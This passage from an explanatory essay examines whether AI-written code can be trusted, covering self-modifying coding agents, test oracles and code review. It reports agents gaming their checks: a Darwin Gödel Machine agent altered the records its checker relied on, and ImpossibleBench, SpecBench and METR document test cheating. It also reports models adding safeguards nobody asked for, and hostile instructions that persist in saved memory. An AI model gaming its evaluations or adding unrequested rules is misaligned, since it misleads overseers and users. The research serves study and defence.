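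*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 14 products whose makers document some lasting change to the agent. Thirteen save things like memories, instructions or small reusable tools. Three can change the harness, though the entry for one of these includes features its maker has only announced. No maker documents retraining the product's model on a customer's code.

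Zhou and colleagues suggest several reasons for this pattern. A saved note is a small piece of text that someone can read, limit to one project, and delete. Changes to the weights could spread one customer's private code or bad shortcuts to others, and undoing them means restoring an earlier version of the whole model. Researchers do experiment with training that changes the weights. In one system, an agent plants bugs in existing projects, tries to repair them, and learns from the results. Its score on a standard set of repair tasks rose by 10.4 percentage points.

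### From proof to measurement

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter form of self-modification in 2003. The program in *Gödel Machines* can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is useful and that it would gain nothing by continuing to look for a better one. It starts with axioms describing its hardware and original code, and with a utility function, a formula for how well it is doing. Its proof searcher works through possible proofs. Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006* (2007), explains that a rewrite could even destroy the proof searcher, provided the proof supports it.

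This would largely solve the assurance problem, because every new version would come with a proof that the change was worth making. The proof would still depend on the axioms and the utility function being right. A bigger obstacle is that nobody can prove such things about a modern coding agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a new testing tool, which may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. The practical way to find out whether a change helps is to try it.

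*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) relies on measurement instead of proof. It starts with an improver, a short program that uses a language model to produce better versions of other programs. Because the improver is also a program, the system can apply it to itself:

```
new_improver = old_improver(usefulness, old_improver, language_model)
```

Here, `usefulness` measures how much an improver helps on other tasks. The method leaves the language model unchanged and assumes that an improver that works well on those tasks will also be good at improving itself.

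STOP handled algorithmic puzzles, not general software work. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, extended the idea to an agent that can edit all of its own code, including its tools and prompts. In each round, the best agent so far looks through the results of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and builds it. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the record. It ranks the agents with this formula, in which cost and time are averages per problem:

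```
utility = 0.50 * score
        + 0.25 * (1 - cost / $10)
        + 0.25 * (1 - time / 300 seconds)
```

Costs above $10 count as $10, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its utility. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent replaced its tool for overwriting whole files with tools for changing selected lines. It also built a tool for finding where a project defines a function. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent receives a real project and a bug report, and tests check whether its fix works.

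In the formula, saving $2 per problem adds 0.05 to the utility, the same as ten percentage points of benchmark score, so a cheaper but noticeably less capable version could rank equally high. The formula doesn't include security, so an edit that made the agent's code less secure would lower the utility only if it also worsened the score, cost or time.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The agent of Robeyns and colleagues always builds on the best version so far, which can lead to a dead end if the best next step starts from a weaker version. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by keeping many versions in an archive, which begins with a single simple agent. It repeats four steps:

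1. **Selection:** The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores have a better chance, as do those with few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Self-edit:** The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature. The system gives this proposal back to the parent as a coding task, and the parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
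3. **Evaluation:** On SWE-bench Verified, the new agent starts with 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
4. **Archive:** A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Among other things, the agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to choose the best one.

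Two comparisons support the design. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working version, a bad edit made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The improvements also carried over to a newer model and a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score.

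However, the system sometimes scored well by defeating the check. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop agents from claiming to have run tools when they hadn't. One version got a perfect score after two edits without solving the problem. The check depended on records made by the agent's own code, which the agent had altered despite instructions to leave the relevant part alone. Such cases were more common when the agents could see the checking functions. An ordinary coding agent can also cheat on a product's tests, but here the version that cheated could have become the parent of later agents.

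### Later systems and an exhausted benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its rules for selection and archiving, or the procedure for choosing what an agent should improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that last procedure editable. Its agents developed ways to keep a lasting memory and track their own performance, and these methods also helped when the researchers transferred them to a different kind of task, grading answers to mathematics problems. But the evaluation stayed fixed, as did parent selection in the main experiments, and the researchers say the results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

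According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by looking at an agent's whole line of descendants, not only the agent's own score. HarnessFix diagnoses repeated failures and repairs only the part of the harness that seems responsible. In the results Zhou and colleagues collected, it raised the score on part of SWE-bench Verified from 45.3% to 57.3%. Live-SWE-agent, which writes tools for itself during a task, went from 70.6% to 75.4%. These figures come from different models and budgets, so they don't show which method is best.

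SWE-bench is now much less useful as a benchmark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes it as saturated, meaning models score about as high as the test allows. A self-modifying loop can't use such a test to tell good edits from bad ones, because almost every version passes. Some scores may also be too high because models had already seen the tasks or their solutions. Zhou and colleagues cite a project that uses newly collected tasks and found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified.

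It is also unclear how much of these loops' gains come from changing the agent and how much from making more attempts. The survey describes a study that compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with the same budget for each. Harnesses that a loop had revised didn't consistently beat simple methods that spent the budget on extra attempts, and the revised harnesses' gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

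### When models write an AI company's code

None of the self-editing agents above changed the underlying model. AI companies change the model when they train a new one, and they increasingly use their existing models to write the code. Anthropic reports that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

This figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Like most such figures, it doesn't measure how much of the code people read. Anthropic considers it conservative, partly because the company's tracking has gaps. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experiments. Anthropic says that engineers direct and review the work, and that a separate automated reviewer checks each proposed change.

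Anthropic says that people still choose most of the goals and judge which results to trust, and that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without them, so the 80% figure doesn't show that Claude is improving itself unaided, either. Still, the company has much the same assurance problem as a small self-modifying loop, because one version of a system helps produce the next.

### Why evidence about one version may not apply to the next

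Suppose the clinic's owner tests an agent thoroughly and is satisfied with it. That night, the agent edits its own instructions. She tested version *n*, but version *n* + 1 will write tomorrow's code. To rely on the old test results, she needs a reason to think the edit didn't affect anything the tests checked.

A new version can score higher overall and still be worse for its users. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of tasks on which a new version improves and the share on which it gets worse. If, out of 200 tasks, a new version solves 14 that its parent failed and fails 8 that its parent solved, those shares are 7% and 4%, and the score rises by three percentage points. But if the eight tasks it now fails all involve access to patient records, the clinic would be better off with the old version.

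Scores can swing widely between versions. In the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, versions 12, 13 and 14 scored 44%, 27% and 53%. With only 50 tasks, some of this could be chance, which makes it risky to pick whichever version scores highest. If 15 versions each had a 45% chance of solving any given task, the highest score among them would still average about 57%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot are consistent with this effect. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select agents, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent, which was not selected for its score, got about 14% on both. The best agent did improve on the original, but by less than its score on the selection tasks suggested.

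Mistakes in saved instructions can also last much longer than mistakes in a single answer. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve an agent's harness using records of a simple board game. Every recorded move was legal, but in some records a square happened to repeat. In 15 of 60 runs on those records, the model added a safeguard against a violation that had never occurred. It added no such safeguard in 60 runs on records without a repeated square.

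One model, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate may be very different for other models. The problem disappeared when the researchers told the models that the list of rules was complete. But a loop that only added safeguards kept the false one. It did no harm in the game, so a test that looked only for failures would not reject it. On a real project, rules like this could accumulate in the instructions until they conflicted with useful ones.

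Hostile text is more dangerous when a loop can save it. If an attacker hides an instruction in a bug report or web page, an agent without memory may follow it once, but an agent that records it as a useful lesson can repeat it in every later session. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) demonstrates a related attack, in which tampered benchmark tasks led a self-editing agent to adopt instructions that produced insecure code elsewhere. Deleting the original text may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent copied a malicious skill (a saved set of instructions) into new skills it wrote, and the copies remained after the researchers removed the original.

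### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Reading the source code may not reveal this kind of inherited fault. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a C compiler altered to insert a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Someone reading the login program's source would find nothing wrong, though the trick would still be visible in the compiler's source.

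Thompson then added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations again. After compiling this version once, he could restore the compiler's original source. The altered compiler would turn that clean source into another altered compiler, which would do the same. The source code of both programs would look harmless, because the flaw would be only in the compiled versions. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

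The note in the clinic's `AGENT.md` works in a similar way, though by accident. An engineer can restore the permission check and find nothing wrong in the application's code, but the system that writes the code will bring the flaw back. A reader who knows about the note can find and delete it, but a fault in the model's weights would be much harder to find, because nobody can read billions of numbers as instructions.

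David A. Wheeler published a reply to Thompson in 2005 and developed it in his doctoral dissertation of 2009. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check a suspect one:

```
stage1 = compile(source, using = second_compiler)
stage2 = compile(source, using = stage1)
compare(stage2, suspect_compiler)
```

Here, `source` is the suspect compiler's own source code. The first stage will probably look different from the suspect compiler, because the second compiler generates different instructions, but it should behave as the source specifies. When the first stage compiles the same source, the result should match the suspect compiler exactly. If it does, the source accounts for everything in the suspect compiler. Wheeler showed that the method works on real compilers, including GCC.

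The method works only if the second compiler does not contain the same trick and compiling the same source twice gives identical results. Even then, a match shows only that the compiled program corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source to find out whether it is safe.

A team could use the same approach to check the tools that build its harness, but not to check an agent's edits. Models rarely write identical code for the same request, even when the same model is asked twice, so a difference wouldn't indicate tampering. A model also has no readable source code to compare with its weights. A review by an independent model may still catch mistakes in an edit, but it can't provide the exact match that Wheeler's method depends on.

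### Rules for a loop that edits itself

Three practical rules follow: save every self-edit as a separate version, keep the evaluator where the loop can't change it, and evaluate the agent again after each edit. Together they look like this:

```
candidate = agent.edit(copy_of_harness_and_instructions)
save_version(candidate, parent = agent, reason, evidence)
results = evaluator.test(candidate)        # outside the agent's reach
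if results.better and not results.lost_anything_essential:
    agent = candidate
# otherwise the old version stays in use
```

A version history lets an engineer see when a bad instruction appeared and restore the version before it. It has to include memories and saved skills as well as code, and it should record which version of the agent produced each change to the product. Otherwise, the clinic's engineer could remove the bad note without knowing which other pages had lost their permission checks. Rolling back must also remove anything derived from the bad edit, such as the copied skills in the malicious-skill experiment.

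To stay separate from the agent, the evaluator should hide the test answers and collect its own evidence, for example by recording tool calls outside the agent's code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's checking functions were hidden, but the agent could still alter the records they relied on. The evaluator also needs tasks that weren't used to suggest or choose the edits, since repeatedly selecting edits on the same tasks inflates scores. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, freezes each submission before scoring it on held-out cases.

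Evaluating every edit can be expensive. Few teams would run 200 benchmark tasks after an agent saved a note about a folder's name. Zhou and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to how much an edit could affect. A fact about one project may need only a check that it is still true, while a new stopping rule could affect every task and needs much broader tests. Some products already use lighter controls. Google's Gemini CLI asks for a person's approval before it adopts a memory or skill it has generated, and GitHub Copilot checks a saved fact against the current code before using it.

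Small edits can do serious damage, as the clinic's note shows, so the size of a diff is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. If each edit had a 2% chance of removing an important protection, 50 independent edits would have about a 64% chance of removing at least one. A short set of tests for the most important rules, such as who may read patient records, is practical to run after every edit.

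The agent also needs retesting when someone else changes part of it. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that kept the model fixed through 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, and found that the agent's quality rose and fell with changes to the harness. A supplier can also replace the model while the harness and instructions stay the same, so the version history should record which model was in use.

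## Can passing tests stand in for reading the code?

Passing tests can replace part of what a reader does, because they show that the code behaves correctly in the situations they cover. They are much weaker evidence about situations nobody thought to test, and weaker still if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests or could see them while it worked.

### The oracle problem

A computer can easily run a program on a million inputs. Knowing what each output should have been is harder, and software engineers call this the oracle problem. The problem hardly arises for a program that sorts a list alphabetically, since anyone can check the order. But if the imaginary clinic wants software that shares appointments fairly among its doctors, somebody has to decide what "fairly" means before anyone can test for it.

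Programmers usually get around this by choosing a few inputs and writing down the right answer for each. A lot can go wrong outside those few cases:

| What tests often miss | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Unstated requirements | Nobody wrote down that a cancelled appointment goes to the waiting list, so no test checks it |
| Rare inputs | Reminders go out twice on the night the clocks go back |
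| Hostile users | A patient changes the number in a page's address and sees someone else's appointment |
| Maintainability | The code repeats the cancellation rule in nine files, so the next change to the rule will probably miss one |

Adding more tests of whether a feature works doesn't necessarily reveal security flaws. In Zhao and colleagues' SusVibes benchmark, most of the best agent's working solutions were insecure, even though the tasks have an average of 67 such tests each.

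### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Suppose the clinic's specification lets patients cancel online up to 24 hours before an appointment, and the agent interprets this as "up to the day before". It might write this function and these tests:

```
def can_cancel(appointment, now):
    return appointment.date() > now.date()

def test_can_cancel():
    assert can_cancel(tuesday_9am, monday_8am)       # day before: allowed
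    assert can_cancel(tuesday_9am, monday_11pm)      # day before: allowed
    assert not can_cancel(tuesday_9am, tuesday_8am)  # same day: refused
```

Each `assert` line states something that must be true for the test to pass. All three are true of this function, but the second contradicts the specification, because 11 p.m. on Monday is only ten hours before the appointment. The mistake is now in the oracle as well as the code. If an engineer later corrects the function, the second assertion will fail, and a coding loop told to make every test pass may put the mistake back.

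Having a separate agent write the tests from the specification alone would help, but agents aren't yet reliable at this. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, on 291 tasks. None wrote checks faithful to the specification for more than 63% of the tasks. Some checks were stricter than the specification and rejected correct code. Others missed violations, and most of those misses remained even when the researchers supplied situations known to expose the violation, because the checks still accepted the wrong result.

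The agents in that experiment could look at a correct version of the program while they wrote their checks. An agent testing its own mistaken code has no correct version to look at, so it may well do worse.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Agents sometimes pass tests without writing code that does what the tests were meant to check. Researchers call this reward hacking. StrongDM's agents did it when they took shortcuts to satisfy narrow tests.

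To measure how often this happens, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. They told the agents to follow the written task, and to stop and report any test that conflicted with it. An agent that obeyed would score zero, so every pass counted as cheating.

When the researchers changed one expected answer in the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real projects, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained puzzles. Following the changed test could be defended, because in ordinary work a test is sometimes more up to date than the written description. Cheating is harder to defend in a second version of the SWE-bench tasks, where the researchers kept the original test and added another that contradicted it. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of those tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%.

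Cheating rates depended heavily on how the researchers set up the work. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on puzzles with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Giving GPT-5 a way to hand the problem to a person lowered its rate on the SWE-bench tasks to 9%, though this option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents see their failures and try again, as a coding loop does, raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

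These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also come from 2025 models, but later models cheat too. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, found at least one cheating attempt on 15 of the 20 tasks it audited. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

The graders gave none of those attempts a passing score, but many other graders are less robust. *SWE-Marathon* cites a project that found exploitable graders in more than 15% of tasks across five other benchmarks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests normally examine only the finished code, so they can't show whether the agent produced it legitimately. In an environment that the paper's researchers had hardened against shortcuts, runs with suspicious behaviour succeeded less often than average.

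#### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares tests that agents can see with tests they can't, using 30 tasks that range from a small tool for reading data files to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might sort records and another might group them, while a hidden test does both at once. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets.

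Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines, so at least one program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap, and giving agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably shrink it.

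The researchers call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show reward hacking. That seems right, since an agent can make a mistake in how two features fit together without gaming the tests. For someone deciding whether to trust unread code, though, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. If a clinic's booking and cancellation features work separately but fail together, the system is broken whether or not the agent gamed the tests.

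#### How scoring changes an estimate of ability

METR (2026), a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into the same problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counted as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task ruled out. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how to score those attempts:

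| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

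A team that checks only whether the tests pass is using the bottom row. METR found the cheating by examining how the model reached its answers, and a team that accepts unread code because it passes the tests has no comparable check.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes?

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, code that passes its tests may not be good enough to use. METR has studied this twice by having people review agents' changes as they would a colleague's.

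In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. The reviewers estimated that the four would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work each, for tasks that had originally taken people about 1.3 hours. Four changes are too few for a reliable rate, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

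METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR reported the agents' results relative to that figure to allow for variation in reviewers' judgements.

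After that adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the reported bug or broke another part of the program, which tests are supposed to catch.

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work, since each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, although METR told them that the changes had passed tests. The study still shows that a maintainer who reads the change applies standards that the tests don't cover.

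### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's second study, has 500 problems that expert engineers had already screened for bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

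In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that weren't in the task description. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and bad tests can cause such trouble. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%.

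METR's maintainers found much less evidence of tests rejecting correct code. They reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and disagreed with the tests on only one problem. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether it had. A weaker model's code may fail a badly written test and also be wrong, in which case METR's review would not count the test as mistaken.

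OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The flaw most relevant to unread code is tests that cover too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and a review by agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%.

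If a test covers too little, a coding loop stops before the work is complete. If a test requires the wrong behavior, the loop may keep changing correct code until it is wrong. The benchmarks' tests came from working projects, and specialists had checked many of them. A test suite that an agent wrote for the clinic last night has not been checked this way.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the clinic's tests are all correct and the booking system passes every one. The failure rate could still be above zero, and a simple formula gives a limit. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

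```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
p ≈ 3/n              # because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3
```

If the true failure rate is above 3/*n*, the chance of running *n* trials without a failure is less than 5%. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that fewer than about 1% of uses fail, and 3,000 support a claim of about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a clinic that handles 500 bookings a day would still have a failure about every two days.

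The formula requires trials that are independent and representative of real use, and 3,000 bookings chosen at random from the clinic's records would nearly meet those conditions. The same number of tests written by an agent would not, because the agent chose the cases, many of them probably resemble each other, and none covers a situation the agent overlooked. The formula would give a failure rate below 0.005% for the 60,624 tests in the Bun port, but that number would be meaningless, and users still encountered things the port had broken.

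The program also has to stay the same, so a system that agents revise every night may never build up a long record for any one version.

#### One failure in a billion hours

For software that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour. By the same reasoning, if the failure rate is constant, supporting a claim of at most one failure in *T* hours takes about 3*T* hours of testing without a failure. That much testing is manageable for a website. For aircraft controls, where a failure could kill everyone on board, the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. Testing to that target would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would need 34 years, and if one failed, the engineers would have to fix the fault and start again.

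In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software. They were writing about software that people had written and read, so the problem isn't specific to AI code. But engineers who can't measure reliability by testing have to rely more on other evidence, which has traditionally included reading the code.

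#### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, but attackers deliberately choose inputs that don't. Suppose the clinic's site reveals its patient records in response to one request in ten billion. At 500 requests a day, patients would take about 55,000 years on average to send that request by accident, and no realistic amount of random testing would find it. An attacker who works out what the request looks like can send it whenever they like.

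The failure rate is tiny for the clinic's patients but 100% for the attacker. More successful tests with ordinary requests won't change that, because the attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Hiring someone to attack the site would provide better evidence, but a failed attempt would show only that this person didn't find a way in within the time available. To rule out every request that would let an attacker in, the clinic would need a different kind of evidence, such as a formal proof.

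### Stronger ways to test

Several established methods make tests harder to game or extend them to cases nobody thought of. They differ mainly in where they get the oracle, which is the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct.

**Withheld tests**, such as StrongDM's hidden scenarios, are the most direct answer to gaming. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they had less information. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and stopped tampering, but other forms of cheating remained. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent one set of tests and keep another for the final check. The second set should test features in combination, as *SpecBench* does. At the clinic, a withheld test could book an appointment, cancel it, and check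 that the next person on the waiting list gets the offer. A withheld test stays useful only if the agent can't see the results and try again, because enough attempts will reveal what the test checks.

**Property-based testing** replaces individual examples with a rule that must hold for every input. A tool then generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. The cancellation rule could look like this:

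```
for any appointment and any time before it:
    can_cancel(appointment, time) == (appointment - time >= 24 hours)
```

The tool would soon try a time like 11 p.m. on Monday and find the agent's mistake. Here the rule is about as long as the function, so writing it amounts to writing the function again. For bigger features, a rule can be much simpler than the code. For example, "No page shown to one patient contains another patient's name" applies to the whole site, and nobody has to work out what each page should look like. But the rule must come from the specification, because an agent that misread the specification as "up to the day before" would write the same mistake into the rule.

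**Fuzzing** runs a program on very many random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. It needs almost no oracle, because a crash is nearly always a bug. It is good at finding rare inputs that cause failures and some of the flaws that attackers exploit, particularly in programs that manage their own memory. But it won't detect a page that loads normally and shows the wrong patient's appointments, unless someone adds a check for that.

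**Mutation testing** checks whether a test suite notices changes to the code. A tool makes a small deliberate change, such as deleting a permission check, and runs the suite. If every test still passes, no test protects that check. The clinic's owner could use this to learn which protections an agent might remove without anyone noticing. But the tool can alter only code that exists, so it won't reveal a missing rule. It also can't tell a correct test from a mistaken one. If the tool changed `>` to `>=` in the `can_cancel` function above, the agent's third test would fail, and the tool would count that as a success even though the test enforces the wrong rule.

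**Comparison with a trusted older version** is the best oracle where it is available, as it was for the Bun port. A team runs the same inputs through the old and new programs and investigates every difference. This catches unwritten requirements only if the inputs exercise them, and the old program's mistakes carry over. If the clinic asks an agent to reorganise its booking code, the existing site can provide thousands of expected answers, but none for a new feature.

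## Can people or other models review code as fast as it is written?

People can't read code as fast as agents write it. AI reviewers can keep up, but they accept many of the faulty changes that pass the tests.

A reviewer with six hours a day for reviews can give 12 changes 30 minutes each. If agents raise the number of changes to 20 a day, each gets 18 minutes. If the changes are also 50% longer, the reviewer has to read two and a half times as fast to keep up. Otherwise the team has to find more reviewers, let a queue build up, or merge some changes unread.

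### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and gave them a year to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but review changed a great deal over the same period.

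| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The falling percentages understate the change because the total was growing. If people were still reviewing about 89% of pull requests in early 2025, roughly nine times as many now go without any human review.

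Human review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. If the new code had been breaking things quickly and obviously, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

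It is much weaker evidence that quality held up. A steady merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient, since approving every change would produce a merge rate of 100%. If the revert rate is steady, the number of reverts still grows with the number of changes. Most importantly, people revert a change only after they notice a problem. If an agent at the imaginary clinic removes a permission check, the revert rate will stay flat until someone discovers that patients can read each other's records.

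The company's records didn't cover outages, security flaws or how hard the code had become to maintain. Bug fixes rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old mistakes or new ones, but developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

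The company was also a favourable place to try AI coding because it set no limits on spending for the tools. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect on output is 1.46 times rather than 2.09, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company.

### Longer queues and fewer releases

Faros, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reports a larger effect on review. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the periods of highest use, the median time in review was 441.5% higher, and teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review by a person or an AI.

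The 441% rise in code-review time that Michels and colleagues describe comes from work-tracking systems, which record how long a task stays in the review stage, including the hours when nobody is looking at it. It doesn't mean that reviewers spend five times as long reading. Average time in review rose less, by 199.6%, which suggests that ordinary changes slowed down more than those that were already slow.

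The report's figures on quality are harder to interpret. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, but incidents per month rose by 57.9%. If both figures cover the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros also reports that developers merged 16.2% more of them. The figures may cover different teams, since each measure needed data from only six companies. The report also includes only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so it leaves out anything that stayed the same.

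Independent researchers have found a similar bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

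The researchers argue that human work, such as reviewing pull requests and launching applications, holds back the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at 0.25 they are poor substitutes. A simplified version of the model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, looks like this:

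```
output = (0.5 * code^(-3) + 0.5 * human_effort^(-3))^(-1/3)
```

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

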